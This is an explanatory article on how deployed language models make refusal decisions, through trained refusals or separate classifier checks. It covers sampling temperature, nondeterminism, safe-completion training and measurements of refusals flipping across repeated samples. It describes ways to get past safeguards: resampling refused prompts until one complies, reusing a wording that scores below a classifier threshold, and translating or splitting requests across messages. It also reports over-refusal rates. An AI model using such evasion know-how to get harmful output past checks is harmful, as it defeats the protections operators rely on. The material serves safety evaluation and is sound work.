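# Separating refusal decisions from sampled text in deployed language models

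## What it means to separate the decision to refuse from the text

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time by predicting what comes next. Companies that offer these models to the public want them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help making a biological weapon. They can do this in two broad ways. They can train the model so that it tends to write a refusal. They can also add a separate component, such as a classifier or a fixed rule, to decide whether the request goes ahead.

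A model generates text partly by chance, so a request that it refuses on one try may succeed on the next. The second approach can prevent this variation by making the decision in a separate check. However, a consistent decision can still be wrong, in which case the error recurs on every try.

### How a model picks its words

Models work with tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives the length of a token as roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude models. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The system then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again with the longer text.

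Temperature, written $T$, is a setting that acts just before the draw. The system divides every logit by $T$, so that token $i$ with logit $z_i$ has the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Raising the temperature $T$ flattens the token probabilities and makes the text more varied. Lowering it sharpens the probabilities, and as $T$ approaches zero the top token takes nearly all the probability, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains. In that limit, called greedy decoding, the system always takes the most probable token without sampling.

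Suppose someone sends a harmful request, and the answer can start with only three tokens. "I" begins the refusal "I can't help with that", while "Sure" and "Here" begin answers that comply. Let the logits of "I", "Sure" and "Here" be 3, 1 and 0.

| Opening token | Logit | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" (refuses) | 3 | 100% | 98.0% | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| "Sure" (complies) | 1 | 0% | 1.8% | 11.4% | 23.1% |
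| "Here" (complies) | 0 | 0% | 0.2% | 4.2% | 14.0% |

At a temperature of 1, this model refuses 84% of the time, but a user who sends the same request five times has a 57% chance of getting at least one compliant opening ($1 - 0.844^5$). That chance is 90% at a temperature of 2 and still about 10% at 0.5. Real models have far larger vocabularies, and an answer that opens with "Sure" can still turn into a refusal, although according to *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a few greedily decoded tokens are typically enough to tell whether a model is refusing. The calculation shows only how quickly a modest chance of compliance adds up over repeated tries, and how often real refusals flip has to be measured.

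One reason not to always decode greedily is text quality. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that always choosing the likeliest text produces repetitive and overly generic writing, while sampling from the full distribution sometimes selects very improbable tokens that spoil the text. Its remedy, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. This reduces the risk in the example but doesn't remove it, since with a total of 90% at a temperature of 1, "Here" is excluded but "Sure" is still drawn about 12% of the time.

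Developers may not be able to change the temperature. Pozo Ramos notes in *temperature*, a Real Python reference entry, that Anthropic's API rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6.

Even where a developer can set the temperature to zero, the output is not perfectly repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post, traces the cause to rounding. Computers round when they add numbers of different sizes, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the batch size can change that order. The lab gave one open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace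 as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab kept the order of the operations constant, all 1,000 answers were identical.

This effect is probably minor for refusals, since a refusal usually shows long before the hundredth token and rounding can change the choice only when two tokens almost tie. A worse weakness of greedy decoding is that it always takes the top token, whatever that token is. If the logits were 3 for "Sure" and 2.9 for "I", greedy decoding would comply every time, while sampling at a temperature of 1 would refuse 46% of the time.

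### Two ways to produce a refusal

When a model writes its own refusal, it samples the text the same way it would sample an answer. The system has no separate record of a decision, so a person or a program has to read the text to find out whether the model refused.

A separate check produces a verdict, often based on a number, and ordinary program code acts on it. The code may return a notice to the user, cut off the answer or send the request to another model. None of this depends on whether the model samples the token "I" or the token "Sure". The check may still examine the sampled text, and whether it does makes a large difference to how steady the result is.

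### Where a check can stand

The system can decide to refuse as soon as it receives the request, before the model has written anything. Blocking the request at this point saves the compute needed to generate an answer, and the user sees no harmful text. But the check can only predict what the answer would have contained. A question about how a toxin acts on nerves might lead to a textbook paragraph or to something dangerous.

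A check on the finished answer needs no such guess, because it has the text. But the user has to wait until the model is done, which is unwelcome in products that show the answer word by word. Those products can run the check while the model writes and stop the answer partway, though the user may already have seen some of the text. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal from the company's current classifiers can arrive before any output or in the middle of an answer, and developers should discard any partial text. An earlier help page, Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, describes the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor both inputs and outputs for material related to weapons of mass destruction.

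A check can also read the model's activations, the numbers the network computes to produce each token. The model already computes these, so a small classifier that reads them adds little computation, and it can use information that may not show in the wording. However, it needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents someone else's model usually lacks.

The last place to apply the refusal decision is to an action. Many models now work as agents that search the web, run commands or edit files by proposing tool calls. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes the sequence for tools that a developer supplies. The model's response stops with the marker "tool_use" and contains the tool's name and inputs, then the developer's code runs the tool and sends back the result. Before the tool runs, the developer can apply any rule, for example that no command may delete files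 outside one folder. This suits harms that happen only when a program does something, but it doesn't help when the text itself is harmful, as with instructions for a weapon.

### Two formulas

Most of these arrangements come down to a score and a threshold. Write $x$ for the request, including the conversation before it, and let $s$ be a function that gives a harm score. A check on the request blocks when

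$$s(x) \geq \tau$$

where $\tau$ (tau) is the threshold that the operator has chosen. Nothing in this expression is random. If the score is 0.82 and the threshold 0.7, the check blocks the request today and tomorrow, at any temperature, however many times the user sends it. This holds as long as the check does not itself sample its verdict and the operator leaves both the classifier and the threshold alone. The rounding that Thinking Machines Lab described can presumably affect a classifier too, but it would matter only for a score that sits almost exactly on the threshold.

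A check on an answer blocks when

$$s(x, Y) \geq \tau$$

The capital $Y$ stands for an answer the model samples, so it is random. The rule is still fixed, in that it always returns the same verdict for the same request and answer. But the user sends only the request, and the model samples a new $Y$ each time, so the same request can lead to different outcomes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers a harmful request 100 times. It writes 84 refusals, which score 0.05, 12 answers that comply in full, which score 0.9, and four that comply in veiled language, which score 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, the check blocks the 12 full answers and passes the rest. It is right to pass the refusals, since they contain nothing to block, but it also passes the four veiled answers. The check cuts the chance of getting harmful text on each try from 16% to 4%, which is a useful reduction, but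 a user who tries 20 times still has a 56% chance of getting it at least once. A request check that catches the request prevents this, but one that misses it leaves the user with the full 16% chance on every try.

The same two formulas cover the other positions. A check that runs while the model writes applies the second formula to the part of $Y$ that exists so far. A check on an action also applies the second, because the model sampled the proposed action. A check that reads activations falls under the first formula if it happens before the first token of the answer, and under the second if it continues while the model writes.

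### Repeatable, correct and hard to evade

A safeguard is "deterministic" if the same input always gives the same output, though people often use the word as praise and tend to read more into it. Even sampled text can be deterministic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an update to SGLang, open-source software for running models, that lets a developer attach a seed to each request. The seed is a number that fixes the random draws, so the output repeats even at a temperature above zero. If the model happens to draw "Sure" under that seed, it will comply on every rerun.

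A check is correct if it blocks what the operator wants blocked and nothing else. A repeatable check can still be incorrect. For example, a rule that blocks any request containing the word "kill" is repeatable, but it will always block a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process and allow a request for a way to poison the neighbour's dog.

A check can judge nearly all ordinary requests correctly and still be easy to evade, because few of those requests come from people trying to get past it. A classifier trained on plainly worded requests may fail when someone translates a request into a rare language or splits it over several messages. Being hard to evade does not make a check accurate either, since a check that blocks every request cannot be evaded but wrongly refuses almost everyone.

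Because the check is repeatable, an attacker can't get past it by resubmitting a refused prompt, which would otherwise be the easiest method. The drawback is that once an attacker finds a wording that scores below the threshold, that wording passes every time, and anyone else can use it too.

### Counting the errors

A check produces a false positive when it blocks something harmless and a miss when it lets something harmful through. The false positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that the check blocks, and the miss rate is the share of harmful traffic that it lets through. For a given classifier, lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false positives.

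Operators often do not know which of their blocks were mistakes, because finding out means having someone judge each case. What they can always count is the flag rate, the share of all traffic that the check blocks, rightly or wrongly. If a fraction $h$ of the traffic is harmful, then

$$\text{flag rate} = (1-h)\times\text{false positive rate} + h\times(1-\text{miss rate})$$

If a check with a false positive rate of 0.5% and a miss rate of 10% screens a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, it blocks 900 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones. The flag rate is 0.59%, close to the false positive rate, and about 85% of the blocked requests are harmless. Both are normal when harmful requests are rare, and a low flag rate alone doesn't show how many harmful requests got through.

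### Three kinds of refusal in one service

*Handle streaming refusals*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, lists three ways the company's API currently handles refusals, each with its own response format.

| Kind of refusal | What the developer's program receives |
|---|---|
| A classifier stops the request or the answer | A normal response with the stop reason "refusal" |
| The input fails a validation check, including one for copyright | An error with a code in the 400 range |
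| The model itself refuses | Ordinary text |

A classifier refusal comes with a field that can name the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", so a program can recognise it without reading the text. It also counts as a successful response, and Anthropic warns that monitoring based only on error rates will miss it. Validation errors come from fixed rules, many of which have nothing to do with harm. For example, Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that the model returns one when a developer tries to switch off its thinking. The same model runs separate classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, in addition to any refusals it writes itself. Refusals written by the model have no special label, so a program has to read the text to count them.

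Anthropic states that harmless cybersecurity work can trigger the classifiers' "cyber" category and that useful life sciences research can trigger "bio". Re-sending a refused request to the same model "usually results in another refusal", according to Anthropic. Continuing the conversation doesn't help either until the developer removes or rephrases the message that triggered the classifier, which makes sense if earlier messages are part of $x$. Anthropic does not explain why re-sending only "usually" fails, but the two formulas suggest one reason. A block on the request should recur every time, while a block partway through an answer depends on what the model writes on that attempt.

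## Refusal trained into the model

A base language model, which has only learned to predict text, complies with most harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The base versions wrote harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of them. The chat versions, which had also received safety training, did so for 0% and 2.1%. There was no filter between the user and the model, so the refusals came from the model's own weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

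### Examples and preferences

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on requests paired with good answers. For a harmful request, the good answer is a refusal. If $x$ is the request and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the example answer, training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to each token, given everything before it. Reducing this sum makes the example refusal more probable, token by token.

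Developers then train on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method, a model compares the answers using written principles.

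Refusal training shifts the model's output probabilities rather than installing a rule. After a harmful request, "I" becomes a very likely opening and "Sure" an unlikely one.

### What the training changes

Much of that shift happens at the very start of the answer. On the 330 harmful instructions, the Llama chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma chat model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues then took a set of harmful answers and compared the base and chat versions at each position $k$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

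$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{chat}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

The sum is over every possible next token $v$. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. So if a harmful answer had already begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

The researchers also made the base models begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, without any safety training. The base models had already learned that a refusal tends to follow such an opening in ordinary writing.

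Qi and colleagues suggest why refusal training has little effect beyond the first words of an answer. People who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then refuse, so the fine-tuning data contains no examples of this. Reinforcement learning scores only the answers that the model samples. Once nearly all of those open with a refusal, training can rarely correct what comes after "Sure".

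These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and newer methods affect text further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a method that presents training examples in stages. Averaged over three models, the method suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO.

Other researchers have looked for refusal in the activations. Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), averaged a model's activations over harmful instructions and over harmless ones and subtracted one average from the other:

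$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Refusal closely tracked a single direction $r$ in the space of activations. Adding $r$ to the activations made models refuse harmless instructions, which suggests that the direction helps to cause refusals.

That picture now looks too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each, along with a core of shared features. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and for refusal. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations separate harmful from harmless text more clearly as the answer gets longer, although the signal shows mainly at special tokens that the researchers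 insert. These findings are one reason to use a separate check that reads the activations.

### Reasoning about a written policy

Training on examples and preferences teaches a model the developer's policy only indirectly, through thousands of individual judgments. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the policy text itself to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

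OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It puts the relevant part of the safety policy into the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation, and has a model, not people, write example answers to safety-related requests. The reasoning in these answers refers to the policy. A grading model, which is also given the policy, filters out poor answers. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples. Since the reasoning still cites rules that are no longer in the prompt, the model has to learn to recall them. OpenAI then trains the model with reinforcement learning, again using a grader that is given the policy.

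RLHF and Constitutional AI may also start from written policies, but they use the policies only to label the training data, and the model never trains on the policy text.

In OpenAI's main example, a user asks, in a simple letter-substitution code, how to pay in a way the police can't trace, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The model, o1, decodes the request in its reasoning, works through the policy on helping with crimes and refuses. A filter that matches words would miss the coded request.

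OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on StrongREJECT, a set of jailbreak prompts, and on XSTest, which measures over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). The o1 models did better on the two tests taken together. Stricter training alone would probably have improved the StrongREJECT score but worsened the XSTest score.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

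Deliberative alignment still taught o3, a later model, to choose between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) uses a question about fireworks to show where that causes problems. A user asks for the current, battery, wire length and resistance needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. The wording fits both someone preparing a licensed display and someone building a bomb. Requests like this, with both legitimate and harmful uses, are called dual-use.

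Suppose a yes-or-no check gives the request a harm score of 0.6. If the threshold is 0.7, the request passes and the bomb-maker can get a full specification. If the threshold is 0.5, the check blocks it and the display technician gets nothing. Both users sent the same words, so no threshold can serve both. A check on the finished answer could at least detect whether it contained the electrical values, but it would still have to pass or block the whole answer.

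OpenAI's o3 behaved much like such a check. It answered the question in full, then refused a blunter version that asked for the same information. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained with the new method, declined to give the values but named the fire-safety standards for professional displays, recommended the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit template without numbers. This response gives a bomb-maker little help, and the technician can carry on but still has to find the numbers elsewhere.

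To train this behaviour, OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, graders then give each answer a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

With invented scores, four answers to the fireworks question might compare like this:

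| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specification | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| General guidance with a few usable values | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| General guidance and alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Because the reward is the product of the helpfulness and safety scores, a dangerous answer gets no reward however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. The product also determines how cautious the model should be when it is unclear how the grader will rate an answer. A full answer with a helpfulness of 1 has an expected reward equal to its expected safety score, so in this example general guidance has the higher expected reward whenever that score is below 0.6. Training thus builds something like a threshold into the model's behaviour.

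OpenAI changed its policy to match, so that refusal depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, rather than on whether the request seeks advice for wrongdoing. The model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for instance, but not actionable instructions. It should still refuse a user who states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

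### How safe-completions compared with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, both models resembled o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differed in architecture, data and general ability. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic four times each, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

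In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Safety on openly malicious prompts stayed about the same overall, but fell slightly on those about illegal acts. GPT-5 Thinking scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. The controlled result is better evidence for the method, since GPT-5's lead could have other causes.

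Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale in the controlled pair. That figure overstates the improvement, because a bare refusal scores one point and a refusal with some safety education scores two. A model can therefore gain a point by adding a paragraph that OpenAI trained it to add.

The unsafe answers also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. In the controlled pair, safety on these prompts was equal and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

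OpenAI also had people judge answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour without showing them its policy or the models' names. In the controlled pair, reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. For GPT-5 Thinking and o3, the safety figures were 90% and 85%, and the helpfulness figures 56% and 32%. The human ratings therefore support the automatic grader's finding that helpfulness improved. Safety improved modestly, and reviewers still judged about one answer in ten unsafe.

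### Later versions

By 2026 OpenAI had made this approach its standard. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main measure on difficult prompts is the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's answer and actions stay within policy. OpenAI runs these tests on the model alone, without its classifiers. The biology results, as percentages, were:

| Requests and desired result | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
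|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: safe answer | 95.8 | 94.3 | 99.8 |
| Dual-use: safe answer | 92.6 | 91.1 | 97.0 |
| Harmless: no over-refusal | 91.7 | 98.9 | 97.8 |

Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra cut unsafe answers to dual-use requests from 8.9% to 3.0%, while over-refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%.

OpenAI also trained Astra to follow a stricter boundary, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers higher-risk. With the boundary on, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity requests it would normally help with. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that even at the normal setting, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

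Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a high rate of harmless responses to harmful single requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

### The case for leaving the decision here

The model that writes the answer is often the system best able to interpret the conversation. A classifier can receive the same conversation, but operators tend to choose a small one because it has to run on every request, and a small classifier may not follow a coded message or a long technical exchange. A model that can interpret a request well enough to answer it can probably also recognise what the answer could be used for.

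This matters most when the harm becomes clear only gradually. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger, and reports significant gains over earlier models. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than previous models did. A model that does this can ask what the user is trying to do and take the reply into account.

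The main model can also give part of an answer, as GPT-5 did with the fireworks question. A separate check can stop an answer or send the request elsewhere, but to rewrite the answer it would have to generate text itself. When the main model refuses, it can include its reason, so a user it has misunderstood knows what to clarify. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a shift in research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. Its method aims to improve what a refusal contains without changing which requests the model refuses.

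Refusal trained into the model is also practical because it needs no second system for the operator to run, wait for or keep consistent with the main model. It is included wherever developers use the model, even in products whose makers would never have built a classifier.

OpenAI accepts much of this case but calls training one layer of defence, and adds classifiers, monitoring and account bans. It trains the model and the classifiers for biology separately so that they are less likely to fail on the same requests.

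### What training does not provide

A trained model doesn't produce a harm score. It does have a probability of refusing a given request, which is the total probability of all the answers that refuse:

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid x) = \sum_{y\ \text{refuses}} \pi(y \mid x)$$

No one can add up every possible answer, so an operator has to estimate this figure by sampling many answers or predict it from the activations. Even an exact figure would measure how often the model refuses, not how likely the request is to be harmful. An operator can calibrate a classifier's score by checking, for example, whether about 80% of the requests that score 0.8 are harmful, but the text of a refusal contains no score to calibrate.

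A model trained to refuse doesn't produce a score, so the operator has no threshold to adjust. Astra's stricter boundary is the closest equivalent, but it only switches between settings that OpenAI trained in advance. A biology company that preferred GPT-5.6 Sol's lower over-refusal rate can't set Astra to match it. With a classifier, the operator could test a new threshold on last month's traffic, count how many blocks it would add or remove, and deploy it the same day.

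Changing which requests the main model is trained to refuse means training it again, and the new version then needs fresh tests because other behaviour may have shifted. A new version may also fail to refuse requests that earlier ones refused. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio describes an early variant of the model that, with its biology classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. Earlier models tested in the same way had not shown this problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in that test. The assessment took less than three weeks, so a correction can be quick. In the meantime, the separate safeguards made up for the missing refusals, since every variant with the full production set refused throughout.

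Developers can adjust a model's behaviour without retraining by changing its system prompt. When Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm less well than earlier models, Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat product. That change doesn't apply to developers who use the models through the API and write their own system prompts. On claude.ai, the model still samples its answer, so the new instructions make a good response more likely but don't guarantee one.

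## How much a model's refusals vary from sample to sample

Most safety tests send each harmful prompt to a model once and record whether it refuses. That gives a fair average over many prompts, but it can't show whether the model would have complied with a refused prompt on the next try. Researchers have to send the same prompt repeatedly to find that out.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. The prompts came from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and asked for harmful material directly, without any jailbreak. The models had no system prompt.

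A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, a partial answer (limited information with warnings) or full compliance. Larsen counted a prompt as flipped if its answers did not all have the same label. The table gives the share of flipped prompts.

| Model | All 20 answers | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
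| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |

Over all 20 answers, 18% to 28% of prompts flipped. The figures for single temperatures are lower partly because a flip is less likely to appear in five answers than in 20. The average flip rate across the four models still rose from 7.8% at a temperature of 0 to 19.4% at 1.

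Raising the temperature made the labels less stable, but it did not make the models more compliant overall. Full compliance was rarest at a temperature of 1, where it made up 3.0% of answers. Larsen suggests that some of the high-temperature answers were too incoherent to help anyone.

### What lies behind the flips

A prompt with 19 refusals and one partial answer counts as flipped, so the headline figures include many small changes. Larsen therefore recounted with only two labels, refusal and compliance. The average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance, and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals. By the last count, about one prompt in nine got full compliance on some tries but not on others.

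Stability also varied by topic. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. Of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. An operator worried about one kind of harm therefore needs figures for that kind.

Some flips were the judge's errors. At a temperature of 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 of the prompts, but the judge gave mixed labels to nine of those sets. At least nine of this model's 81 flips at that temperature, or 11%, came from the judge alone. The share could be much higher, because this method detects judge errors only where all five answers match. If the judge gave mixed labels at the same rate across all 876 prompts, it would account for about 51 of the 81 flips.

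The same check on Llama found mixed labels for only one of 643 prompts, and Larsen could not run it on the other two models. The judge ran at a temperature of 1, which probably contributed to its errors. A guard model that samples its reasoning before giving a verdict can vary in the same way.

A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of them. When Larsen kept only those answers, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Judge error may not explain the whole drop, since the answers on which judges disagree are often borderline cases where the model really did vary.

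Larsen also used Llama 3.1 8B to estimate how many answers a tester should collect for each prompt. At temperature 0, a single answer matched the majority label of all five answers for 98.7% of prompts. At temperature 1, a single answer matched it for 90.3% of prompts, and the majority of three answers matched it for 94.8%. Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten for a test that mixes temperatures.

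Using the majority label suits a tester who wants to know what a model usually does, but not one who is worried about users who keep trying. If a model refuses a prompt 19 times and answers it fully once, the majority label is "refusal", even though such a user needs only the one answer.

### The chance of at least one failure

For persistent users, the relevant quantity is the probability of failure on each try. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, estimates it with a method from reliability engineering, where engineers run a part under stress until they can tell how often it fails. Each answer counts as a Bernoulli trial, which is an event with two possible outcomes and a fixed probability $p$ of failure. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ tries is

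$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 2% of the time. The chance that it complies at least once in 50 tries is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. This chance passes 50% at the 35th try and 95% at the 149th. At the same rate, 100,000 such requests across all of an operator's users would produce about 2,000 compliant answers.

Rates this low are hard to detect. A prompt with a 2% chance of compliance has a 67% chance of producing 20 refusals in a row, so Larsen's test would usually miss it. Larsen saw full compliance at least once in 454 of the 3,504 prompt-model combinations. For those combinations, a user would need a median of only two tries. But this median leaves out prompts that would have succeeded on, say, the 60th try, so it is a poor guide to how many tries a typical prompt would take.

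Broadwater tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on 90 prompts covering 18 kinds of risk. In a conventional test, with three answers per prompt at a temperature of 0, GPT-OSS scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma 0.978. Broadwater then collected 100 answers per prompt at the same temperature, 9,000 for each model. The difference between the two models now looked much larger, though its size depended on what counted as a failure:

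| Definition of failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful content, or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% |

The first row is the best indicator of danger. Broadwater's judge had to mark safe, general answers as failures if they didn't explicitly refuse, so the failures in the second row could include many of the safe completions that OpenAI now trains for. The third row also counts broken text, which is a nuisance but doesn't reveal harmful information.

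Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 made little difference to the failure rates of three of the models. For GPT-OSS, the rate on the broadest definition of failure fell from about 8% to 3%. Lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable, but these results give no reason to assume it makes them safer.

### When tries are not independent

The formula works best when a user sends the same prompt in a new conversation each time. Each response is then a fresh draw from nearly the same distribution, so once $p$ is known, one result doesn't help predict the next.

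In several ordinary situations, repeated tries are not independent draws with the same refusal probability $p$. If the user argues with a refusal instead of starting again, the refusal becomes part of the input and changes the probability of the next one. If the user rewords the request, each wording has its own $p$. With a fixed seed or a temperature of 0, the model mostly repeats itself, so the 50th try adds little to the first. Broadwater also notes that rate limits and temporary server conditions can make results correlated, and treats independence as an approximation.

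A more serious mistake is to put an average over many prompts into the formula. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests, measured over 100 prompts. If every prompt has a 2% chance of success, 50 tries at each will succeed at least once on about 64 of them. But if the model always complies with two prompts and never with the other 98, the average is still 2%, and 50 tries at each will succeed on only those two.

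Broadwater's figure of 5.4% for Gemma is an average of this kind. Five prompts that failed every time would be enough to produce it, and at a temperature of 0 something close to that is more likely than failures spread evenly across prompts. In both cases the average gives the correct expected number of failures across all traffic, provided that users send the prompts in the same proportions as the test. It doesn't give the chance that one user succeeds by retrying, because that depends on how the failures are spread.

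### Why temperature 0 still varies

At a temperature of 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text across all five seeds for only 73% of Larsen's prompts, and Qwen 2.5 for only 18%, although the seed should make no difference at that temperature. The likely cause is the rounding effect that Thinking Machines Lab traced to the size of the batches in which servers process requests.

The order of additions can change a computed sum. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Real systems keep more digits, but each token depends on a very large number of additions.

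Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time. This showed that the variation is not caused by the processor's parallel cores finishing in a different order each time, which many engineers had blamed. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would also return the same answers, but each user controls only one of those requests.

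With a large batch, each core can add up all the numbers for one request. That would leave some cores idle with a small batch, so the software splits one request's sum among several cores and then combines their subtotals. This adds the same numbers in a different order, which can change the result slightly because of rounding. If that changes which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, the model generates every later token from a different text.

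The lab solves this with batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the processor, and a batch-invariant one adds each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Three operations in a language model need such kernels: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens).

Attention is the hardest, because processing a long text is too slow unless several cores share the work. Ordinary software sets the number of pieces and divides the text evenly among them. The lab instead fixed the piece size, so a 1,000-token text always splits into three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232.

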